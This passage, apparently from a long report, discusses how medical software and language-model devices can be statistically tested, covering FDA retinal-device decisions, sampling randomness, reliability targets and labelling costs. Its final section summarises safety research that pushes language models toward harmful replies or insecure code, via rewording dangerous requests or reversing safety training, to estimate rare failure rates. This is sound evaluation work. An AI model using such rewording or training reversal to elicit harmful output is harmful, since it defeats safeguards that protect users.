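Later FDA decisions on retinal software follow the same pattern. Innolitics' *K203629* (2021) records that when the makers of IDx-DR changed its user interface, they relied on software verification, validation and a usability study, and submitted no new clinical data. For a later version, they ran the software on data from the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022) reports a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, again with confidence intervals. Reusing the trial data makes versions easy to compare but adds no new patients to the evidence.

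A competing device, AEYE-DS, received FDA clearance in November 2022. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022) lists acceptance criteria of more than 82% sensitivity and more than 87% specificity. In a trial of 531 people, the device achieved 93.0% sensitivity and 91.4% specificity. The criteria differ from IDx-DR's, so the FDA does not hold every retinal device to the same pass mark. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total. As in the IDx-DR trial, experts at a reading centre set the standard of comparison.

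### The draft guidance of 2025

The FDA set out a general approach to devices with learned software in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), published on 7 January 2025. It had planned to publish the draft by the end of September 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). In July 2026 the FDA still listed it as a draft and "not for implementation", so manufacturers could read it as a sign of the agency's thinking but not as settled policy.

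In the draft, the FDA distinguishes a *model*, the mathematical construct that makes a prediction from new data, from the device that contains it. For many of the software documents, it refers manufacturers to its 2023 guidance, which uses the Basic and Enhanced levels. It adds chapters on matters that a pump manufacturer would not face, such as managing the data, describing how the model was developed and validating its performance. Another chapter covers monitoring performance after sale.

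The FDA had already asked makers of heart monitors or retinal devices for separate test data, repeatability checks and confidence intervals. In the draft, the FDA particularly emphasizes subgroups. It wants evidence on whether a device benefits people of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages similarly.

The IDx-DR trial shows how hard it can be to collect that evidence. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on sensitivity. But only 12 of the 819 people in the analysis were Asian, and about three of them had retinopathy if it was as common among them as among the others. If the software had missed one of those three, nobody could have told whether the miss was due to chance or a real weakness. To get a useful estimate for a small group, a manufacturer has to recruit many more people from that group than a random sample would contain.

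### What an average can hide

A sensitivity of 87% is an average over everyone with the disease, so an individual patient's chance of a correct answer can be higher or lower. Suppose that 1 in 100 people with retinopathy has an unusual retina on which IDx-DR always fails. There would be about a 14% chance that none of the 198 people with the disease in the trial had such a retina. Even if two did, missing both would lower the measured sensitivity by only one percentage point, far less than the width of the confidence interval.

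Sensitivity also gives every missed case the same weight. A patient with moderate retinopathy may come to no harm by waiting a year, but one with proliferative retinopathy, where fragile new blood vessels grow in the eye, could lose their sight. Abràmoff and colleagues looked at proliferative cases separately, and IDx-DR detected all 16. By the success-run formula, that result supports only a claim that sensitivity is at least 83%, with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 99% would take 299 such patients without a miss. At the rate they appeared in the trial, IDx would have needed complete results from about 15,000 people to find that many.

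The Heart Association's defibrillator goals deal with severity better, because they set a stricter limit where a mistake would do more harm. But they still allow rare disasters. The 97% limit for normal rhythm allows up to three wrong recommendations in 100, and it counts a brief, harmless shock and a fatal one as the same error. Neither the Heart Association's goals nor the targets for IDx-DR set a separate limit on the probability that a mistake kills or blinds someone.

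## Whether learned and sampling models fail at random

IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 people in its trial who had more than mild retinopathy. Given the same photographs again, it would presumably have missed the same 25, because its parameters were locked. A language model that leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary might include it on the next attempt.

A manufacturer can measure the failure rate of either model in the same way, as long as each test uses a new input. The IEC's reasoning implies instead that the language model's randomness should make it easier to measure, because the IEC accepts estimated rates for random hardware failures but not for systematic failures. The randomness matters when testers repeat an input or when a doctor asks the same question twice.

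### Fixed parameters, random choices and busy servers

A *classifier* assigns each input to one of a few categories. For example, it may label a photograph of a retina as showing retinopathy or not. If its parameters don't change after training, it does the same arithmetic on the same photograph every time, so it is as repeatable as the program that reads a pump's keypad. Engineers may be unable to describe the photographs on which it fails, but those photographs form a fixed set, just like the failing inputs of an ordinary program.

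A sampling model makes random choices as it writes. Suppose one is summarising a patient's record and has to write the unit for a dose. It assigns a probability of 95% to "micrograms", which is correct, and 5% to "milligrams". If the software picks according to those probabilities, one summary in 20 will state a dose a thousand times too high.

Developers can adjust the randomness with a setting called *temperature*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the software squares them, and the chance of "milligrams" falls from 5% to about 0.3%. At 2 it takes their square roots, and the chance rises to about 19%. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the most probable word.

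Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choices but does not necessarily remove the errors. Suppose that on one record in ten, the model gives the wrong unit a probability of 60%, and that the other nine records are like the first example. At a temperature of 1, it gets the unit wrong in 10.5% of summaries. At a temperature of zero, it is always right on the nine records and always wrong on the tenth, so it fails 10% of the time. If the wrong unit had a probability of 40% on the tenth record, setting the temperature to zero would reduce the failure rate from 8.5% to zero. A manufacturer has to measure the effect, because the temperature alone does not determine it.

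Computers usually generate random choices from a starting number called a *seed*. An engineer who recorded the seed could make a sampling model repeat its choices and reproduce a failure. If the seed counts as one of the conditions, even these failures are systematic. But the doctor does not see the seed, and it has nothing to do with the patient, so the failure is random from the doctor's point of view. It is still not a random hardware failure in the IEC's sense, because no hardware has degraded.

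A language model may give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, summarises an explanation that Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published in September 2025. It begins with rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

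In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), a software blogger, Thinking Machines Lab said that a language model's output can vary for the same prompt because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the sums. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can decide which word the software picks when two are almost equally probable. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text may change too. One common theory was that the variation arises because chips run many calculations at once and add up the results in whichever order they finish, but the lab replied that running a language model usually involves no additions of that kind.

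The lab also ran an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by Morph, a company that sells code-editing software. When the lab used routines whose arithmetic did not depend on the batch size, all the outputs matched. Morph puts the overhead of making a model fully repeatable at about 34%.

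The experiment counted two outputs as different even if they differed by one harmless word, so the 80 outputs are not a count of errors. But the experiment shows that a manufacturer cannot assume that turning off a model's random choices makes it repeatable. The number of other people using a server is hard for an outsider to observe, like the conditions Littlewood described in ordinary software. A manufacturer that controls the server could recreate that number, while a hospital that rents access to the model probably could not. A classifier's score on a shared server might vary for the same reason, but its answer would change only if the score was extremely close to the cut-off between two categories.

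### A failure probability for each input

One formula covers all these models. Let q(x) be the probability that the model fails when it receives input x, and let P(x) be the probability of that input in the operational profile. The overall probability of failure is the average of q(x) over the profile:

p = sum of P(x) × q(x) over every input x

For a repeatable program, q(x) is 1 on inputs where the program fails and 0 on all others, so the formula reduces to Ladkin and Littlewood's sum over failing inputs. For a sampling model, q(x) can take any value from 0 to 1.

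Suppose that a hospital uses a sampling model to summarise patients' records, and counts a summary as a failure if it leaves out an allergy:

| Type of record | Share of records | q(x) | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Long | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Allergy mentioned only in a scanned letter that the model cannot read | 5% | 100% | 5.0% |
| All records | 100% | | 7.3% |

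More than two-thirds of the failures come from the scanned letters, on which the model fails every time. A sampling model can therefore fail every time on some inputs and at random on others, and knowing that it draws its words at random does not show which kind of failure is more common.

To measure p, the hospital could draw records at random and run the model once on each. Chance then affects both which record is drawn and which words the model generates, but each test still fails with probability p. If the model starts afresh each time and the records come from different patients, the success-run formula applies, and 59 records without a failure would support the same claim as they would for a repeatable program.

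Tudor's objection that only the environment is random is weaker for sampling models, because they can fail at random even when given the same record each time. Their overall failure rate still depends on the environment, since they would fail more often at a hospital with more scanned letters.

### What repeated runs add

Running 59 copies of a pump's program on one recording was worthless, but running a sampling model 59 times on one input is informative. If a hospital asked the model for 59 summaries of one patient's record, and every summary mentioned the allergy, it could claim with 95% confidence that the model would mention the allergy in at least 95% of summaries of that record. This is a success-run test of q(x) for a single record. The hospital could not extend the claim to the next patient, whose allergy might be in a scanned letter.

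Suppose a tester draws m inputs at random and runs the model k times on each, with fresh random choices every time. The share of runs that fail is an estimate of p, and its variance, which measures how much the estimate would differ from one such test to another, is:

Var(q) / m + E[q(1 − q)] / (mk)

Var(q) is the variance of q(x) between inputs, so it is large if the model fails often on some inputs and rarely on others. The tester can reduce the first term only by using more inputs. E[q(1 − q)] is the average variance between runs on the same input, and more runs per input reduce the second term. When q(x) is always 0 or 1, the second term is zero, so repeated runs add no information.

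The *standard error*, the square root of the variance, is roughly how far an estimate is likely to be from the true rate. Suppose that the true failure rate is 5% and the tester can afford 100 runs:

| How the failures are spread | Standard error, 100 inputs run once | Standard error, 10 inputs run 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of inputs always fail and the rest never do | 2.2 points | 6.9 points |
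| 10% of inputs fail half the time and the rest never do | 2.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Every input fails 5% of the time | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |

In the first row, Var(q) is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The standard error is the square root of Var(q) divided by the number of inputs, which is 2.2 percentage points for 100 inputs and 6.9 for 10. With 10 inputs, there is about a 60% chance that none is a failing input, and the tester would then see 100 successes and estimate a failure rate of zero. In the last row, every input is alike, so how the tester divides the runs among inputs makes no difference.

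Running each input once gives 2.2 points in every row, so the tester does not need to know how the failures are spread. With a fixed number of runs, using a new input each time is never worse than repeating old ones. A report that a model answered correctly in 950 of 1,000 runs is hard to interpret without knowing how many different inputs were used. If there were only 20, the 1,000 runs could give little more information than 20 runs on different inputs.

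Repeated runs can still be worthwhile when inputs are scarce. Three experts may need to agree on a label before a photograph can be used in a test, whereas running the model again takes very little work. If the tester kept 100 inputs but ran each one 10 times, the standard error would fall from 2.2 points to 0.7 in the last row, fall only to 1.6 in the middle row, and stay at 2.2 in the first. Repeated runs save less work for written summaries, because someone has to check every new summary for mistakes.

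Repeated runs also show how the failures are spread, which affects what a doctor should do about them. A doctor who doubted an answer might ask the model again, or software could ask three times and take the majority answer. The results for the same three models would be:

| How the failures are spread | Chance that one of two answers is right and the other wrong | Failure rate for the majority of three |
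|---|---|---|
| 5% of inputs always fail | 0% | 5% |
| 10% of inputs fail half the time | 5% | 5% |
| Every input fails 5% of the time | 9.5% | 0.7% |

The model in the first row always gives the same answer to the same input, so its mistakes would look as trustworthy as its correct answers. A consistency check would rank it best of the three, although all three are wrong equally often. The model in the last row gives the least consistent answers, but asking it three times and taking the majority answer would remove most of its errors. Taking the majority makes errors more likely on inputs where a model is wrong more than half the time.

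### Checking that an error has gone

Repeatability also helps engineers correct faults. If a pump reads 10 as 100, a programmer can change the code and replay the same key presses from the same starting state. If the pump now reads 10, that single replay is enough to show that the change works for that input.

One success is much weaker evidence of a fix with a sampling model. Suppose the model leaves out an allergy in 5% of its summaries of a particular record. A developer notices one of these failures, rewrites the instructions and runs the model again. The allergy appears, but it would have appeared 95% of the time without any change. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that record is now below 5%, the developer would need 59 successes in a row.

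Manufacturers usually rerun old tests after each change, which is one of the ways they show that the change has done no damage. A sampling model that fails one of these tests 5% of the time will usually pass it, then fail months later after an unrelated change that the developer may wrongly blame. Fixing the seed would make the tests repeatable, but each test would then check only one of the many answers the model might give to that input. Sampling is therefore a problem for process assurance, but statistical testing on new inputs does not depend on getting the same answer twice.

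### Advice to the FDA on generative AI

The FDA discussed the subject at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, on 20 and 21 November 2024. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) defines *generative AI* as models that mimic the structure and characteristics of their input data to generate "derived synthetic content", such as text or images. The definition depends on what a model produces, so a language model that always gave the same answer to the same question would still be generative.

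The committee discussed how to evaluate such devices before sale, manage their risks and monitor them in use, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024). In *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Discusses Total Product Lifecycle Considerations* (2024), the law firm Jones Day concluded from the meeting that additional regulatory controls may be needed.

On 6 November 2025 the committee met again to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that experts still raised concerns about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support.

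The q(x) formula is hard to apply to therapy by chatbot. A patient's second message depends on the model's first reply, so two conversations that begin identically can soon have little in common. A tester would therefore have to treat a whole conversation as one trial, like a whole session of an operating system, rather than treat each message as a separate trial. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a failure when many different replies are acceptable.

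### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency distinguishes these devices from earlier software partly because they accept open-ended inputs and produce varying outputs for similar inputs. The FDA also considers it impractical to test every input such a device might receive.

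The impracticality of testing every input is the FDA's 2002 point about branching again, and it does not rule out testing a random sample. The point about variable outputs combines two problems. A model may give different answers to the same question because it samples its output at random. It may also give different answers to two wordings of a question, even if it always answers the same wording the same way. Running one wording many times would not reveal the second problem, so testers would need a sample of the wordings that patients and doctors actually use.

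The FDA suggests assessing a device's competence, much as medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors. The first stage, benchmarking, would test the device's clinical knowledge, safety, communication and ability to handle new situations. It would not involve patients in a clinical study. In the second stage, clinical confirmation, the manufacturer would show that the device works as intended in real or representative conditions. Mondaq lists several possible methods, from running the device on old patient data to a randomised trial.

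A benchmark score measures a failure rate only if its questions are a random sample from the operational profile. Examiners tend to choose questions that cover a syllabus, and a model could answer them all correctly but still fail on the scanned letters in a hospital's records. Clinical confirmation could measure the failure rate if the manufacturer drew its cases at random from patients like those the device will be used on. A doctor's exam also relies on the assumption that someone who can answer hard questions will seldom get easy ones wrong, which may not be true of a language model.

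The paper also proposes grading risk by what the device does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A device that only provides information under a clinician's supervision would be at the lower end, and one that acts alone where a mistake could have severe consequences would be at the top. This grading is closer to the safety classes of IEC 62304 than to a target failure rate.

None of this is policy. The FDA says in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a page introducing the paper, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate the agency's expectations for evidence. Comments were due by 19 October 2026. Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the FDA had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop a policy.

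### Has the FDA authorised a device built on a language model?

After the paper came out, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. In June, UpDoc, which makes software for people with type 2 diabetes, had announced FDA clearance of its product, which it called the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc, 2026).

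The two statements may be compatible. The FDA counts a device as enabled by generative AI only if the generative model is integral to its output or functionality, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). UpDoc lets patients report their blood glucose by voice or text and tells them how much insulin to take. The law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Weekly Inference*, explains that the language model handles the conversation while a deterministic algorithm calculates the dose. On that view, the language model is a way to enter and receive information and may not count as integral, although patients who talk to it might well think it is.

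The public record does not settle the matter. The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 as a drug dose calculator. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, notes that the record gives no model version or temperature. At the time of writing, Innolitics was also unsure whether UpDoc's announcement referred to this clearance or to a newer one.

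The FDA reviewed UpDoc largely through process assurance. The decision summary cites IEC 62304, puts the software at the "major level of concern" and lists clinical studies as "not applicable". UpDoc may make certain changes after sale without a new application, but these changes must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", and the changed software must pass all automated tests.

Deterministic dosing does not protect a patient if the conversation supplies the wrong number. Suppose a patient says that her glucose is "one fifteen" and the software records "one fifty". The algorithm will then calculate the right dose for 150 when her glucose is 115. This resembles key bounce, except that the software might record the same patient's number correctly a minute later. Innolitics argues more generally that the main risk is whether the language model extracts the right facts and sends them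 to the right place. A manufacturer could measure that risk by sampling recordings from many patients and counting how often the software gets a number wrong. It could reduce the risk by having the app read each number back for the patient to confirm.

Other companies want a generative model to write the clinical content. Aidoc's First Read analyses chest X-rays and drafts preliminary reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). A breakthrough designation gives a manufacturer more help from the FDA during development and review, but not permission to sell the device. Harrison.ai received one for similar software. In its November announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company said that the FDA had not cleared or approved the product and that only 16% of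 devices with the designation had ever received marketing authorisation.

The FDA has found it easier to fit some software built on large models into its existing approach. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced clearance for a chest X-ray product built on a *foundation model*, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the product detects suspected abnormalities and marks where they are. As with earlier devices, a tester can compare these marks with experts' marks and calculate the product's sensitivity. A drafted report is harder to score because it may identify the right abnormality but describe it misleadingly.

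Patients may encounter generative devices before the FDA authorises one. The FDA's TEMPO pilot programme lets companies collect data from actual use without first obtaining authorisation. MedTech Dive gives the example of Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

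## How small a failure rate testing can show

Whether a program is hand-written or learned, the lower the failure rate a manufacturer wants to demonstrate, the more tests it needs. If no test fails, the success-run formula gives these numbers at 95% confidence:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure | Time on one machine, at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1 minute |
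| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 3.5 days |
| 1 in a billion per hour | About 3 billion hours | About 342,000 years |

The last row is for a system that runs continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, so testers count hours of operation instead of separate trials. When the failure rate is small, showing a rate half as large takes twice as much testing.

The numbers of demands in Annex D of IEC 61508 are these figures rounded up. For continuous systems at 95% confidence, Annex D lists 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 3 billion for SIL 4. In the table as Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, the figure of 460,000 hours (4.6 × 10⁵) for SIL 1 at 99% confidence appears to be a misprint, because 95% confidence already requires 3 million. Going by the pattern of the other cells, it should be 4.6 million (4.6 × 10⁶).

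### One failure in a billion hours

The limit of one failure in a billion hours comes from the flight controls of civil aircraft. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could show that a program met it. They called a system ultrareliable if it failed less than once in 10 million hours.

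They accepted, as Littlewood does, that a program's failures are random in use, and they assumed that the probability of failure per input stayed constant. This assumption favours testing, because if the probability changed during a flight, testers would have to measure it at each stage.

Their example is a system that is allowed to fail on one 10-hour flight in a billion, or about once in 10 billion hours. If it failed at that rate, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies, each with its own inputs, would shorten the wait to 114 years.

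Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in 1993 by asking how long a program that has never failed will go on working. According to Littlewood, they showed that a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. One way to derive this is to assume that failures occur at a constant rate λ, and that every value of λ seems equally likely before the test. A program with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so a long run without failures makes high values of λ less plausible. Averaging over all values of λ, weighted by how plausible they now are, gives:

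probability of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This is one half when t = t₀. t₀ has to be about a billion hours for the chance of failure in the next hour to be one in a billion. An engineer who already had good reasons to expect a low failure rate would get a better figure, but most of the confidence would come from those reasons and very little from the test.

Software may still be this reliable. Littlewood points out that some systems have proved extremely reliable over years of use, but nobody could have demonstrated this before they went into service.

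### Finding and fixing faults

A *reliability growth model* estimates a program's current failure rate from its whole history of failures and repairs. If each repair has made failures rarer, the model extends the trend. This seems to make better use of test results than counting only tests of the final version.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to model how a program's failure rate falls as it is repaired. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the line they fitted, each repair cut the failure rate by about three-quarters. Their flight system, which handled ten inputs a second, was allowed to fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. The model predicted that the program would reach that rate after 23 repairs.

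But engineers cannot repair a fault until they find it. The model predicted that the 23rd fault would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Real systems also show diminishing returns from testing and repair. Littlewood describes a command and control system that had an estimated mean time to failure of 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and repair. After 74,364 seconds, the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so the rare ones remain to be found. In a large IBM data set he cites, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years.

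His more serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software applies even when the target is modest. The last repair may have introduced a new fault, and the earlier history doesn't show how often that fault will cause a failure. The cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the tests since the repair. If a pump's software fails on test 2,900 of 2,995 and a programmer corrects it, the count goes back to zero. This caution is reasonable, since later changes caused most of the software recalls that the FDA analysed.

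A failure means starting again only if the test plan allows none, although Daniels and Tudor say that any failure does. A manufacturer could plan in advance to allow one failure, and would need about 4,740 tests to support the same claim. But if a test did fail, the manufacturer would have to leave the program unchanged and sell a pump with a known fault.

### Several versions of one program

Another proposal is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and have the system use the majority's output. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail in about one hour in 90 million, and a few million tests of each version would seem enough to show this rate. If the versions always failed on the same inputs, the system would fail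 in about one hour in 280, as often as a single version.

Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and their failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent. Littlewood's explanation is that programmers tend to make similar mistakes and that some inputs are harder than others. A failure by one version therefore suggests that the input is difficult and that another version may fail on it too.

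The extra versions did help. Daniels and Tudor cite Hatton, who analyzed the same experiment and found that a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times as reliable as one version. If the versions had failed independently, it would have been roughly 500 times as reliable.

Butler and Finelli argue that a manufacturer cannot avoid the problem by testing whether its own versions are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate about 3 joint failures in 100 million hours, when the true number is 1,000. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to run the system for as long as they would run a system with only one version.

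Littlewood suggests another arrangement, in which a complex main program has a backup simple enough for engineers to prove correct. If the main program fails once in 10,000 demands and the proof has a 1% chance of being wrong, the two together should fail no more than once in a million demands. This assumes that a flaw in the backup is unrelated to the main program's failures, which he finds more plausible than two programs failing independently. Experts would have to estimate the 1% using their judgement, since testing cannot measure it.

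### Rates that are low enough to matter and high enough to test

Butler and Finelli found an exception to their argument. A system needs much less testing time if it rarely receives inputs in normal use but testers can run it quickly. They kept the target of one failure in a billion 10-hour periods and assumed that each test took a tenth of a second. A system with ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing. The time falls to about 32 years with one input an hour, 16 months with one a day, and 16 days with one a month. They put such systems outside the scope of their paper because engineers do not usually class them as real-time systems.

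Some medical software is slow in this sense. The opioid pump in the earlier example could command an overdose in at most 4 infusions in 10 million. About 7.5 million simulated infusions without a failure would support that claim for the code that reads the keypad. At 320 tests a second, the speed of the system Ashmore describes, one processor core could run them in six and a half hours. The simulated keys would have to bounce as often as real ones do, or the test would be far too easy. Checking the answers would take almost no effort, because the computer would generate each entry from the number the simulated nurse meant to type and could compare that number with the one the code read.

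Manufacturers can sometimes reduce the reliability they need. Engineers at Sizewell B originally wanted a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the software-based protection system. According to Littlewood, experts decided that the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000. The engineers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 was enough.

A diagnostic aid may not need a failure rate lower than testing can show. The FDA authorised IDx-DR although it missed about one case in eight. To show that dangerous mistakes affected fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, a manufacturer would have to test its device on 2,995 patients without such a mistake, a little over three times as many as the IDx-DR trial enrolled. The limit that Butler and Finelli describe is therefore a poor reason for refusing to test such a device. The usual difficulty in testing learned software is knowing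 whether each answer is right.

### The cost of reference answers

A classifier that takes a tenth of a second per photograph could process 299,572 of them in a little over eight hours, but the test would be useless unless somebody knew which patients had the disease. Butler and Finelli had already warned that checking a program's answers could take much longer than running it.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a basis for estimating the cost. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an AI system's notes on a particular case. Each took 17.7 minutes on average, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. A language model could write a rubric for about two cents. The table below assumes that three clinicians each spend 17.7 minutes on every case, at $100 an hour, and that one run of the model under test costs two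 cents:

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases | Clinicians' time | Clinicians' pay | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 52 hours | $5,200 | $1 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,650 hours | $265,000 | $60 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 265,000 hours | $26.5 million | $6,000 |

A company that can afford a clinical trial could probably pay $265,000, but $26.5 million would be too much for most. The cost depends heavily on the task. If a clinician could grade a photograph in two minutes, labelling 2,995 of them three times would cost $30,000. *CLExEval* (2026), a study of how language models reason about difficult cases, needed an estimated 1,000 hours for 5,600 expert assessments, or about 11 minutes each. At that speed, the same labelling would cost about $160,000. A manufacturer can reuse the labels on photographs when it tests a new version, but clinicians would have to read every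 new summary that a language model wrote.

Some kinds of image already have cheaper labels, but these can be unreliable. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists examined 120 X-rays from two large public collections. Each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels.

Even much better labels would contain too many errors to test for a target of 1 in 1,000. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a perfect model would appear to fail on about 30 of 2,995 cases. Having three clinicians vote would reduce the wrong labels to about one, if each clinician was wrong on 1% of cases and their mistakes were independent. But a faint shadow that misleads one radiologist may well mislead another, just as several programs failed on the same hard inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

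*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a way to use doctors' time more efficiently, since it is harder to expand than computing time. A language model works out each answer afresh, and doctors review the cases where the new answer differs most from the old label. This finds many errors using little of doctors' time, but can miss cases where the new answer and the old label are wrong in the same way.

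*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) presents PrecepTron, an AI evaluator calibrated to a small number of doctors' scores. PrecepTron was developed and validated with 9,217 scores from 11 doctors, and it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. That level of agreement could be good enough for comparing two models, but it would not show that a model makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases unless the doctors disagreed about such mistakes less often than that.

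### Estimating rare failures from small samples

For models that sample their outputs, researchers can estimate the rates of some rare failures without waiting for the failures to occur. One method is *importance sampling*, in which testers alter a model so that it fails more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model fails in 100 of 500 runs, and it was 2,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of those failures. Each failure then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 100 / (2,000 × 500), or 1 in 10,000.

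Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often language models gave harmful replies to dangerous requests. They made such replies more likely by adding numbers to each model's internal calculations. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and they report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 runs. The comparison is rough for probabilities that small, because the 10,000 direct runs they used as a check would contain only about one failure.

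Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimated much lower failure rates in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They studied a model that further training had made less likely to write insecure code. They reversed the effect of that training to make insecure code common enough to count, then extrapolated back to the original rate from about 1,000 labelled runs. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000. One of the others was about eight times too low, which would be a serious error in a safety claim.

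Like a reliability growth model, ALE extends a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Reichherzer and colleagues could check the result by running the model hundreds of thousands of times, but nobody could check a rate of one in a billion that way. They tested only one small model, on short pieces of code that a program could grade. A manufacturer of medical software would still need clinicians to label the 1,000 runs.

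Both methods need access to the model's internals or exact probabilities, which a hospital renting a model may not have. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and devote more runs to unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure. They also use signals from inside the model to identify those replies.

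In these experiments, researchers estimated q(x), the probability of failure on a particular input, but a manufacturer needs the average over all its patients. The two can differ greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Importance sampling of this kind also doesn't help with a repeatable classifier, because its q(x) is always 0 or 1.

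*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with rare inputs instead. It divides a rare event into stages. If one input in ten passes each stage, six stages give a probability of one in a million. But the event it considers is a model ranking one chosen piece of text as the most probable, which is much easier to recognise than a misleading medical summary.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also tested different inputs. They measured the probability of an undesirable reply to each of a few hundred questions, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is accurate enough to warn a developer of a serious problem, but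 it might not distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. The forecasts can also change with the choice of test questions, and they assume that users' questions will come from the same distribution as the test questions.

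## What development records can say about a learned model

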